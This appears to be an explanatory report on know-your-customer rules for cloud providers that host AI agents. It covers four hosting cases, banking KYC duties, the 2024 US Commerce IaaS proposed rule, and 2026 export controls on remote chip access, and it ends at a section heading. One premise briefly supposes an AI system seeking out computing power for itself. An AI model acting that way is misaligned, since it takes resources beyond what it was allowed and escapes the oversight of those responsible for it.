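# Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers and deployed AI agents

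## How AI agents are hosted and what customer identification means

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers and, in some industries, to monitor and report what they do. The rules are most developed in banking, where they are used to expose money laundering and terrorist financing. Researchers and officials have recently proposed similar rules for cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which most developers rent, so cloud providers are well placed to notice who is trying to train one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) develops the idea in detail. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule aimed at foreign customers and at the training of large models.

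AI agents book, buy, write code and send messages on a user's behalf. They do this after training has ended, using inference, the running of a trained model to produce outputs. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, remarking only that oversight of it might become a policy tool later. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that the same identification and record-keeping duties can in principle apply to both training and inference, because the companies that allocate chips for training also serve inference requests. Whether these duties would help anyone control deployed agents depends on where the agents run and on how many of a bank's duties a cloud provider could take on.

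### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. But Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in its reply to the notice that the term has no settled definition and covers anything from browsing assistants to groups of agents working in parallel.

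A model by itself only turns text into text. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, calls the model repeatedly, stores its memory and connects it to tools. The scaffold first sends the model the goal and a list of available tools. If the model's reply calls for a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the record and sends the record back. This repeats until the task is finished or a person has to decide something. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an employee gives an agent photographs of receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each one, identifies the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's system. When the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

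These parts need very different hardware. A large model needs AI chips and a lot of memory, while a scaffold needs about as much computing power as a small website. The tools (the mail service, the expense system) usually run on other companies' servers. One agent can therefore run on machines belonging to several companies, none of which runs all of it.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) separates the parties by role. The developer builds the system, the deployer operates it and serves it to users, the user gives it instructions, and the compute provider supplies the hardware. One company may fill several roles. Two further terms are useful for customer identification. A host is a company whose servers run some part of an agent for a customer. A model provider runs a model and sells access to it over the internet, and may also host the scaffold.

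### Cloud layers and four hosting cases

Cloud companies usually sell their services in three layers. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage or networking and installs its own choice of software. With platform as a service, the provider also maintains the operating system and the software that runs the customer's code. With software as a service, the customer logs in to a finished application. The Commerce Department wrote its 2024 proposal for IaaS providers, so the layer an agent runs on has legal consequences.

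Agents are hard to assign to a single layer because the scaffold can run on one and the model on another. Most people host agents in one of four ways.

In case A, the customer puts a scaffold on a cheap rented server and has it call a model over the internet. A typical scaffold is OpenClaw, a freely available agent program. Its setup guide for the hosting company Hetzner advertises "OpenClaw 24/7 for ~$5". The customer rents a small Linux server, installs a container program to isolate the software, starts OpenClaw and controls it from a laptop. OpenClaw's listed requirements include credentials for a model and about 20 minutes. DigitalOcean, another host, recommends four gigabytes of memory and two processors for up to five users, which is a modest machine with no AI chip. The customer ends up with accounts at two companies. The server host runs the scaffold but not the model, and the model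 provider answers the scaffold's requests from its own data centre.

Such installations are common. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), a survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, found more than 21,000 publicly exposed copies of OpenClaw on 31 January 2026, spread across the major hosting providers, with the largest share in the United States. This count is at best a rough guide to the size of case A, because the scan missed copies kept off the public internet, as the developers intended, and some exposed copies may run on home computers.

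Case B is an agent on a managed agent platform, a cloud service that runs the scaffold, and often the model, for the customer. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how the company came to offer one. In 2023 it sold only access to a model, and customers who wanted an agent had to write the loop themselves. Later it released its own scaffold as a software kit, which customers still had to host. On its Managed Agents service, the customer defines the task, tools and limits, and Anthropic runs the loop on its own infrastructure. The service separates the part that calls the model from the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the agent's code runs. It also logs every model call, tool call and result.

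Even here the division is not always clear. Anthropic lets customers keep the sandbox on infrastructure they control, so the agent's code, files and network traffic stay with the customer while Anthropic's servers still run the loop. The platform's customer may also be a business with its own customers. The software company Notion, for example, uses Anthropic's service to run the agents it offers its users.

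In case C, the customer rents AI chips and runs both the scaffold and an open-weight model on them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them on suitable hardware, so no model provider is involved. Chan and colleagues call such deployments decentralised because they bypass the deployers who would otherwise see an agent's inputs and outputs. A customer can sometimes move from case A to case C by keeping the same scaffold, renting a more powerful machine and replacing the model. DigitalOcean's page, for example, lists open-source models alongside Claude and GPT among those that OpenClaw can use.

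In case D, everything runs on the customer's own hardware, so there is no host. It is uncertain how many agents will run this way. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes two opposing pressures. Heavy demand for inference may force operators into the cloud, where KYC rules could apply to them. But distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce much of a larger one's performance, makes it easier to run capable models on private machines.

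| Case | Scaffold runs on | Model runs on | Companies with the customer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A cheap rented server | The model provider's servers | Server host and model provider |
| B | A managed agent platform | Usually the same platform | Platform operator |
| C | Rented AI chips | The same rented chips | Host of the chips |
| D | The customer's own hardware | The customer's own hardware | None |

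### What KYC asks of banks

American banks have four separate know-your-customer (KYC) duties, and only two of them involve checking a passport. People often use "KYC" to mean the passport check when someone opens an account.

The bank must first identify the customer. Federal regulations in eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs* require it to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth, usually before it opens the account. For a US person the number is a taxpayer number; for a foreigner it may come from a passport. If the customer is a company, the bank must also check its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported in February that the Treasury had relieved banks of some repeated checks on these owners but still required them to monitor for suspicious transactions.

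Next the bank must verify what the customer has told it. It needs a written procedure, the customer identification program, that lets it form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It may rely on documents, such as a driving licence or articles of incorporation, or compare the customer's statements with public databases and credit agencies. The bank checks more thoroughly when the risk is higher. The procedure must include rules for when the bank will refuse or close the account if the checks fail. The bank also compares names with government lists of terrorists, and it keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

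The bank must monitor customers for as long as they stay. It has to understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, draw up a risk profile and watch for suspicious transactions. In April, FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that enforces these duties, proposed reworking the programs banks must maintain, but kept ongoing customer due diligence as a core element.

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file a report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. A transaction that is unusual for the customer also qualifies if the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 days after detection to file, or 60 if it has yet to identify a suspect. If a laundering scheme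 is ongoing, it must also immediately telephone the police or another law enforcement authority. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from liability for reporting.

Meeting one of these duties does not satisfy the others. A bank may have a copy of a customer's passport without knowing that the customer is laundering money. Guidance that FinCEN published with other regulators describes customer identification as "only one part" of a bank's program and insufficient to meet the duty to report.

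### What a cloud rule could copy

Identification and verification would transfer from banking with little change. Egan and Heim note that companies already have the necessary documents because their banks require them. Their suggested list for large compute customers includes proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the birth date, nationality and home address of every beneficial owner, all checked against government registries. They would also require customers to state what they will use the computing power for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the core of that list.

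Cloud providers would monitor their customers less closely than banks do. A bank carries out its customers' payments, so it knows the amount and recipient of each one. For the cloud, Egan and Heim propose only "high-level usage monitoring", without access to the customer's code or data, based on figures such as chip-hours that the provider already keeps for billing. They chose those figures with large training runs in mind, which leaves open what a provider could learn from them about an agent.

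Reporting is the hardest duty to carry over from banking, because the cloud has no obvious equivalent of a suspicious transaction. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Most of the factors they suggest concern who the customer is, such as a place on a sanctions list, ties to a country of concern, or funding of unclear origin. A bank files a report because of something the customer did. That approach looks more useful for agents, since an agent can do damage on behalf of a customer with an unremarkable background. To adopt it, legislators would have to define a suspicious act, name an agency to receive the reports, and decide whether to copy the secrecy rules and liability protection that apply to bank reports.

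The banking precedent is also a warning about cost and effort. Egan and Heim recount that regulators barely enforced the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that banks largely ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. They cite an estimate that by 2022, compliance with financial-crime rules cost American institutions $40.7 billion a year. They expected a far lighter burden for the cloud, since only a handful of customers would train models large enough to fall under the rules. Rules covering agents on five-dollar servers would not be limited to so few customers.

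### The argument and its five premises

The case for applying KYC to agents starts with the computers they run on, which often belong to companies that rent them out. Such a company has an account for the customer, can attach a verified name to the account, and can close it. Egan and Heim stress the last point in their comparison with export controls, because a government cannot take back a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud provider can cut off access at any time. A regulator with the same control over agents could find out who was running one, learn when it did harm, and have it stopped.

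For that to work in any of the four hosting cases, five things have to be true together.

1. **A duty attaches to the host.** Some law must cover the company in question, the service it sells and the customer it sells to, and something about the workload or the account must bring the duty into force. Case A offers two companies to regulate, and case D offers none.

2. **The identified customer is the person answerable for the agent.** Bank rules assume a human account holder, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and make payments, observes before asking who the "customer" is once an agent controls a wallet. Its answer is to bind the deployer's legal identity to the agent at the start and to treat the agent as a mere process. Egan and Heim raise a stranger possibility in a footnote, an AI system that seeks out computing power for itself, and want checks that whoever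 rents the machines is a legitimate legal entity.

3. **The host can tell what is running.** A verified name says nothing about whether the customer's server holds an agent, a shop or a game, or about what an agent there is doing.

4. **The host may look and tell.** Technical ability is of no use if contracts or privacy law forbid the host to inspect a workload or to pass on what it finds. Banks have an express legal duty to report, and immunity when they do.

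5. **Acting on the account stops the agent.** Once a bank has closed an account, the customer can no longer make payments through it. Suspending a cloud account shuts down whatever the host itself was running, and the premise is that the agent cannot carry on without it.

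## The 2024 US proposed rule and which agent hosts it would cover

The first of the five premises is that some law places a duty on the host. The nearest thing to such a law in the United States is a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The Bureau published the proposal on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April. It would require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, whatever those customers run, and to report foreign customers who train large AI models. A company that hosts agents might have to identify thousands of customers and never have a training run to report.

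### Two executive orders and one emergency

Both halves of the proposed rule depend on a national emergency that President Obama declared on 1 April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. The declaration let him use powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

President Trump used the same powers to issue Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. He reported it to Congress in the White House's *Text of a Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (2021). The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers. It was aimed at foreign hackers, who often rent an American server, attack from it, then move to another and destroy the evidence before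 investigators can obtain records. Foreign resellers, which buy American cloud capacity and sell it on, make this easier because they may not know who their customers are.

Commerce asked for public comment in September 2021 and received 21 responses. It learned that American providers followed no uniform practice, though most asked for an email address and a payment method before opening an account. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023, before Commerce had published a draft rule. He described the order in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) as a further step under the emergency declared in 2015. Order 14110 added the reports on AI training and extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. Commerce wrote one rule to carry out both orders.

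### What counts as infrastructure as a service

The duties fall on "U.S. IaaS providers". The Bureau of Industry and Security took its definition of an IaaS product from Order 13984. The product must supply "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", and the customer must be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined" on it. The customer typically controls the operating system, storage and applications, but not the hardware. The definition also covers free trials.

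A rented Linux server meets this test because the customer can install anything on it, but an online spreadsheet does not, because the company behind it has chosen the software. The definition explicitly includes virtual private servers, which are portions of a shared machine, "bare-metal" servers, where one customer gets the whole machine, and "managed" products, where the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance.

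Commerce read the definition broadly in the preamble explaining the proposed rule. It included content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers; proxy services, which relay a user's traffic; and domain name resolution, which turns web addresses into numerical ones. It excluded domain name registration.

Only a US person can be a US IaaS provider. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law together with their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. After commenters objected, Commerce clarified that foreign subsidiaries of American companies would not count. DigitalOcean, an American company, would therefore have duties under the rule. Hetzner, a German company, would apparently have none for servers it rents out from Germany.

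### Identifying the customer

If a developer in Brazil wanted to rent a server from DigitalOcean and run OpenClaw on it, the proposed rule would require DigitalOcean to already have a written customer identification program (CIP) suited to its size, products and risks. DigitalOcean would first have to establish whether the customer is a US person and, if the customer is a company, whether all its beneficial owners are too. If the customer and any beneficial owners are all US persons, the rule would not apply to the account.

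Because the developer is foreign, DigitalOcean must collect her full legal name, street address, email address, telephone number, the places from which she will use the server, and her payment method, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It must also record the IP addresses from which she administers the account, with the date and time of each visit. Unlike a bank, it need not ask for a national identification number, because Commerce dropped that idea as unduly burdensome after public comment.

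DigitalOcean must then verify these details before it opens the account. It must form the same "reasonable belief" as a bank, and may likewise use documents or other sources. Its program must also cover failed checks, including when to refuse an account, whether the developer may use a restricted or closely monitored one in the meantime, when to close it, and how a legitimate customer can seek redress. DigitalOcean must keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, which is a shorter period than for banks. It must recheck the information periodically.

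Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposed rule would not make customers say what they will use a server for. DigitalOcean could therefore comply fully without learning that the developer runs an agent.

The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. One foreign beneficial owner is enough to bring an account under the rule. Without this provision, a foreigner could avoid the rule by registering a company in Delaware, which would count as a US person, and renting servers in its name. Providers would also have to require customers to report new beneficial owners. The "customer" is whoever contracts with the provider, and the proposal does not address whether the customer also directs the agent.

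Resellers must run the same checks. An American reseller counts as a provider in its own right, though it may adopt its supplier's program. If the reseller is foreign, its American supplier must ensure that it has an adequate program and must give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If the supplier receives evidence that the reseller is neglecting the program, or is making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, it must take steps to close the reseller's account. It must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem. The Brazilian developer would face an identity check even if she bought DigitalOcean's capacity through a firm in São Paulo.

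Each provider would certify its program to Commerce every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted these filings to include the provider's verification methods, its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers, and details of every foreign account whose holder it had not verified. Providers would also describe their tools for detecting malicious activity and large training runs. Commerce could inspect the programs, carry out its own assessments and request audits. Customers' names would normally stay with the provider until law enforcement asked for them, so the filings would not amount to a government register of cloud customers.

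### Exemptions, special measures and penalties

A provider could be exempted from the identity checks if it convinced Commerce that it deters abuse in another way. It would need an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" with procedures for spotting and responding to "red flags", which are signs of possible malicious cyber activity, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim. The provider might respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police, or decide that no response was warranted. Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared threat data with other companies when deciding whether to grant an exemption, and could revoke the exemption at any time.

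This exemption is the closest the proposal comes to a bank's continuous monitoring, and it may be more useful for agents than the identity checks it replaces. If an agent starts probing strangers' servers for weaknesses, an abuse team may notice, whatever name is on the account. But the proposal defines malicious cyber-enabled activity as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. An agent that talks a pensioner into making a bank transfer might not meet that definition. Commerce also didn't propose a general duty to report red flags, and only asked commenters whether there should be one.

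The stronger "special measures" would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit American providers from opening or keeping accounts for a particular foreign person, or impose conditions on those accounts. The Secretary would first need reasonable grounds to conclude that the person had a pattern of obtaining American IaaS products for malicious cyber activity, or of offering products that others used for it. Similar restrictions could apply to customers in a whole country if a significant number of foreign persons there were doing either. Before acting, the Secretary would consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

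These measures would be slow. Commerce wrote in the preamble that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but the text of the rule would give providers 180 days before they had to act on it. An agent can complete thousands of steps in a day, so the measures are better suited to a persistent hacking group or a negligent reseller than to one misbehaving agent.

Violations would carry IEEPA's penalties. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Someone who wilfully breaks the rule could face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Violations would include failing to maintain a CIP, failing to file a required report, and making a false statement to Commerce. Hosting a customer who turns out to be malicious would not be a violation in itself.

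### Reporting of training runs

The reporting requirement applies when a provider has "knowledge" of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that could result in the training of a large AI model with the potential to aid malicious cyber activity. Knowledge includes awareness that such a transaction is highly probable, and a provider that deliberately avoids the facts counts as knowing them. Commerce did not say how large the model must be. It planned to publish the technical conditions later, possibly including a threshold for training compute, and to revise them as the technology changed.

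The provider would have 15 days to report. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and end dates, the hardware, and the customer's arrangements for protecting the finished model from theft. A transaction could also become reportable partway through. In one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's examples, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client and discovers after training begins that the model will meet the conditions.

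Running a finished model does not trigger a report. The proposal defines training as any process by which a model "learns from data" using computing power, and an agent ordinarily uses what its model has already learned. The agent's scaffold may save notes and feed them back to the model in a later session. This is learning in a loose sense, but it does not change the model's parameters, so it would not count as training on an ordinary reading. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, does change the parameters and would be reportable if the resulting model met Commerce's conditions.

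Under the proposed rule, a provider would have to report a foreign customer who rents chips to train a large model that is good at hacking. It would not have to report the same customer for downloading an equally capable open-weight model and renting chips to run a thousand agents on it. Separate rules on advanced chips may restrict that second rental, but this proposal would not.

### The four hosting cases

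The following cases assume an American host and a foreign customer.

In case A, where the scaffold runs on a cheap rented server, the server host would clearly have to identify the customer, whatever the server's price, because the proposal lists virtual private servers as an example and the customer decides what to install. The model provider would probably have no such duty, even though its model decides each step the agent takes, because its customers only send requests to a model it has chosen and cannot install anything.

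Many model providers rent their computing power. If a foreign model provider ran its model on American servers, the cloud company would have to identify the model provider as a customer. It would not have to identify the people whose agents use the model, unless selling access to a model counted as reselling the servers. The proposal defines a reseller as someone who offers IaaS products to a third party, and access to a finished model does not appear to be an IaaS product.

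Case C is simpler than case A because one company supplies the hardware for the whole agent and must identify the customer. It must file a report only if it knows the customer is also training a large model.

Commerce's definition is broad enough to matter even in case D, which has no host. The preamble counts proxy services as IaaS, so if the customer sent the agent's traffic through a commercial proxy, the proxy company would have to identify the customer even though it does not run the agent. In a variant of case D, the customer keeps its own machines in another company's data centre. In one of Commerce's examples, the company that runs the computers, not the owner of the building, must report training.

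Case B, the managed agent platform, is the hardest to decide. One argument against coverage is that the platform's operator writes and runs the loop, while the customer supplies instructions and picks tools, much like adjusting the settings of a finished application. Another is that the customer does not control the operating system. In 2021, some commenters asked Commerce not to cover companies that sell only platforms or finished applications, while others wanted the broadest possible reading. Commerce replied only that the proposal reflected its "consideration of all relevant comments", and wrote no exclusion for either kind of service.

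The proposed rule arguably covers agent hosts because agents often write programs and run them in a sandbox, and nobody has defined those programs in advance. The US standards agency's definition of software includes programs that may be "dynamically written or modified during execution", which fairly describes an agent's code. The proposal also includes managed products, and it states only that customers "typically" control the operating system. An opponent could answer that the agent deploys this code, not the customer. But the agent acts on the customer's instructions, and on some platforms the customer can upload code directly.

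Going by its wording alone, the proposed rule probably covers a platform that supplies a sandbox for arbitrary code, but probably not one that runs only the agent loop. Anthropic's Managed Agents service could be covered or not, depending on whether the customer uses Anthropic's sandbox or provides its own. If a customer put its own sandbox on a rented server, the server's host would have to identify the customer, as in case A.

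| Case | Must the host identify a foreign customer? | Must it report to Commerce? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Server host: yes. Model provider: probably not | No |
| B | Probably, if the platform runs the customer's or agent's own code | No |
| C | Yes | Only if the customer also trains a large model |
| D | There is no host, though a proxy company might have to | No |

Neither duty applies in any of the four cases if the customer is American. Once the host has established that the customer and all the beneficial owners are US persons, the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal places no further requirements on the account. The host need not keep a record of who the customer is, and Commerce asked whether it should require providers to delete such customers' data. The rule would therefore not cover an American whose agent steals from strangers' bank accounts using a rented server.

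### Objections to the rule's scope

Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to check whether the rule's "broad definitions" might cover their products. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal.

The Coalition's first complaint was that Commerce had not defined "predefined". It argued that a loose reading of the term could make a blogging platform or a folder for family photographs count as IaaS, since users upload material that the provider did not choose. The Motion Picture Association had indeed urged Commerce to include web hosting and domain registration. The Coalition also saw a contradiction in the preamble's treatment of content delivery networks and proxy services, because their customers cannot run their own software in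 any meaningful way. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The Coalition replied that the closest census category, hosting and data processing, contains more than 17,000.

The Coalition's second complaint was that a provider cannot find its foreign customers without checking everyone. Any online customer might be foreign, so a provider facing heavy fines would demand proof of identity from Americans too. The Coalition added that IEEPA covers only transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so checks on American customers would exceed Commerce's powers.

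Commerce had explained its reasons in the preamble three months earlier. It wanted a broad definition because foreign hackers can launch attacks from many kinds of product. It refused to exempt small companies because attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network. On the burden of compliance, it believed that many providers already collected the required information, and it allowed each to design a program to suit its own risks. It also stressed that providers would collect basic details from everyone but would have to verify only foreigners. They would not have to verify an American customer unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold part of it to a foreigner.

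This reply only partly answers the second complaint. The rule's text requires "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person, so a provider cannot just take the customer's word, but Commerce did not explain how much checking would be enough. It acknowledged the difficulty by asking commenters whether the required data would let providers tell foreign customers from others. On the definition, the Coalition's examples of blogs and photo folders seem strained, because the product must also supply computing resources on which the customer can run software. Its point about proxies and content delivery networks is stronger, and the boundary is also unclear for newer services such as managed agent platforms.

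The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also proposed amendments, two of which would remove most of the rule's value for overseeing agents. One would exempt mass-market products, meaning those designed and priced for individuals and smaller businesses, such as the five-dollar server in case A. The other would let providers of the remaining products treat a customer as American based on an American internet address, an American billing address or the customer's own statement. A foreign operator could pass that test by connecting through a proxy in the United States. These changes would spare ordinary users considerable intrusion, and the Coalition doubted that identity checks would deter hackers anyway, but the rule would then cover mainly large corporate accounts.

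The Coalition also criticized the reporting half of the rule, arguing that providers cannot monitor what customers run and would have to rely on customers to report themselves. It further objected that Commerce did not plan to invite public comment on the technical conditions that would determine who had to report.

The dispute over IEEPA matters for any attempt to extend the rule to agents in general, because Order 13984 and the statute behind it both concern foreign customers. If the Coalition is right about the limits of IEEPA, Commerce could not cover Americans who run agents just by amending the definitions, and Congress would have to pass a law. IEEPA also bars the president from regulating the flow of "information or informational materials" across borders. The Coalition raised this restriction about proxies and domain name resolution, and model providers might raise it too, since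 much of what they sell is text.

### Status in late 2026

President Trump revoked Order 14110, one of the two orders behind the proposal, on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March, extended the 2015 emergency for a year from 1 April and listed the other, Order 13984, among the steps taken under it.

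Order 14110, which called for the reporting requirements, is therefore no longer in force. Order 13984, which is behind the identification requirements that would apply to agent hosts, still is. It is less clear whether an order still supports making foreign resellers verify their customers. Order 14110 explicitly called for this, but Order 13984 already mentioned people who sublet cloud services.

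The Department of Commerce has shown little sign of finishing the rule. Its *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) covers work expected between November 2025 and October 2026. The government posted all agencies' agendas online on 3 July and formally published them on 14 August, according to LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A law firm's summary of Commerce's agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), lists rules due within a year, longer-term plans, completed rules and withdrawn ones, but does not include the IaaS rule. The firm's summary of the previous agenda, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, also omits it. That earlier summary does include a cloud rule, but it concerns services supplied by foreign adversaries, not foreign customers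 of American companies.

These omissions are weak evidence that Commerce has abandoned the proposal, because both summaries cover only rules affecting international trade. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* is a better guide to its intentions, and the three rules it lists as the Bureau's most important concern AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which was based on a copy from March 2025. None of these records shows a final rule or a formal withdrawal. American cloud providers therefore have no duties under the proposal today, though Commerce could still try to finalise the identification half under Order 13984.

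## Export controls on renting advanced chips

Export controls provide a second legal basis for customer checks, one that depends on the chip and the customer's nationality. They restrict which goods a seller may send abroad, to whom and for what use. Unlike the 2024 proposal, some of these rules are in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security has applied export controls to advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

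For years, a Chinese company that needed a licence to import a restricted Nvidia chip could use the same chip without one by renting access to it in, for example, a Japanese data centre. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau decided in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014.

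### Who needs a licence

The Bureau narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, though the public can comment until 19 January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice. The rule therefore does not depend on the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal.

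The main provision, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a licence to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre that the shipper knows will give "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power.

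If a data-centre operator in Japan orders Nvidia servers to rent to the Dutch subsidiary of a Shanghai company, and the amount exceeds the threshold, the seller needs a licence because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese. If the operator takes on this customer only after the servers arrive, the operator needs the licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control covers such later changes of use, even by someone not involved in the original sale.

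This licence requirement makes customer checks necessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence" from exporters and data centres, which must find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. "Knowledge" is as broad here as in the 2024 proposal, so a seller cannot safely ignore signs of a Chinese parent. The work differs from the identity check in that proposal. The Japanese operator has to trace a chain of companies to its top, but it could do this without learning whether anyone at the Dutch subsidiary runs an agent, or who.

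The rule also covers services that were already running. The Bureau of Industry and Security's May guidance (2026) did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop ongoing use. A data centre already supplying significant computing power to these customers must now obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will consider applications case by case but has not promised to approve them, so operators may have to choose between keeping a Chinese customer and securing their future supply of chips.

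Data centres in the United States appear to fall outside the new requirement. The Bureau refers at one point to data centres "wherever located", but the licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, none of which happens to a chip that stays in Virginia. The 2024 proposal, which covers American providers, would have closed much of this gap.

Another part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reporting is monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

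### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and the result is the same. The threshold therefore corresponds to

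12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 of the eight-chip servers in which operators usually install them. Newer chips reach it sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough.

Based on figures from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a reasonable guess is that 760 chips could serve tens of thousands of agents at once. Over one day in February 2025, DeepSeek ran its main models for all its users on an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The chips produced 168 billion tokens, the word fragments that models write in, and each user received about 20 tokens a second. At that rate, 760 chips could keep nearly 40,000 agents writing at once. Agents reread long records at every step, which would lower the number, but they also spend much of their time waiting for tools, which would raise it.

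The threshold is small for training. At 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which Order 14110 would have required developers to report a model. But the threshold is far more than running an agent requires, since a customer who rents one eight-chip server to run an open-weight model uses about 1 percent of the allowance.

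It is unclear whether an operator must count the computing power it provides to all its customers from the listed countries together or to each customer separately. The Bureau's explanation refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to access for "companies". A hundred such customers with one eight-chip server each would exceed the threshold if counted together, but none would come close if counted separately.

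However, operators must count the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Otherwise, an operator could put 700 chips in each of several neighbouring buildings and claim that none was over the limit. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider whether they need to keep the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries separate from the rest.

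The provision is better suited to training than to agents. The chips that train a large model must exchange results constantly, so they usually sit in one data centre or in several with fast connections. Agents working on different tasks don't need to exchange anything, so they can be split between operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators and run a fleet of well over 100,000 agents while staying below the threshold at each one. Each operator would see only its own share, and the rule, as its publishers describe it, does not require the five to compare customer lists.

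The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models in China and run inference overseas, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). They might do this because inference is easy to divide among data centres, or because it would let them serve foreign users from nearby.

### Training, running and the four hosting cases

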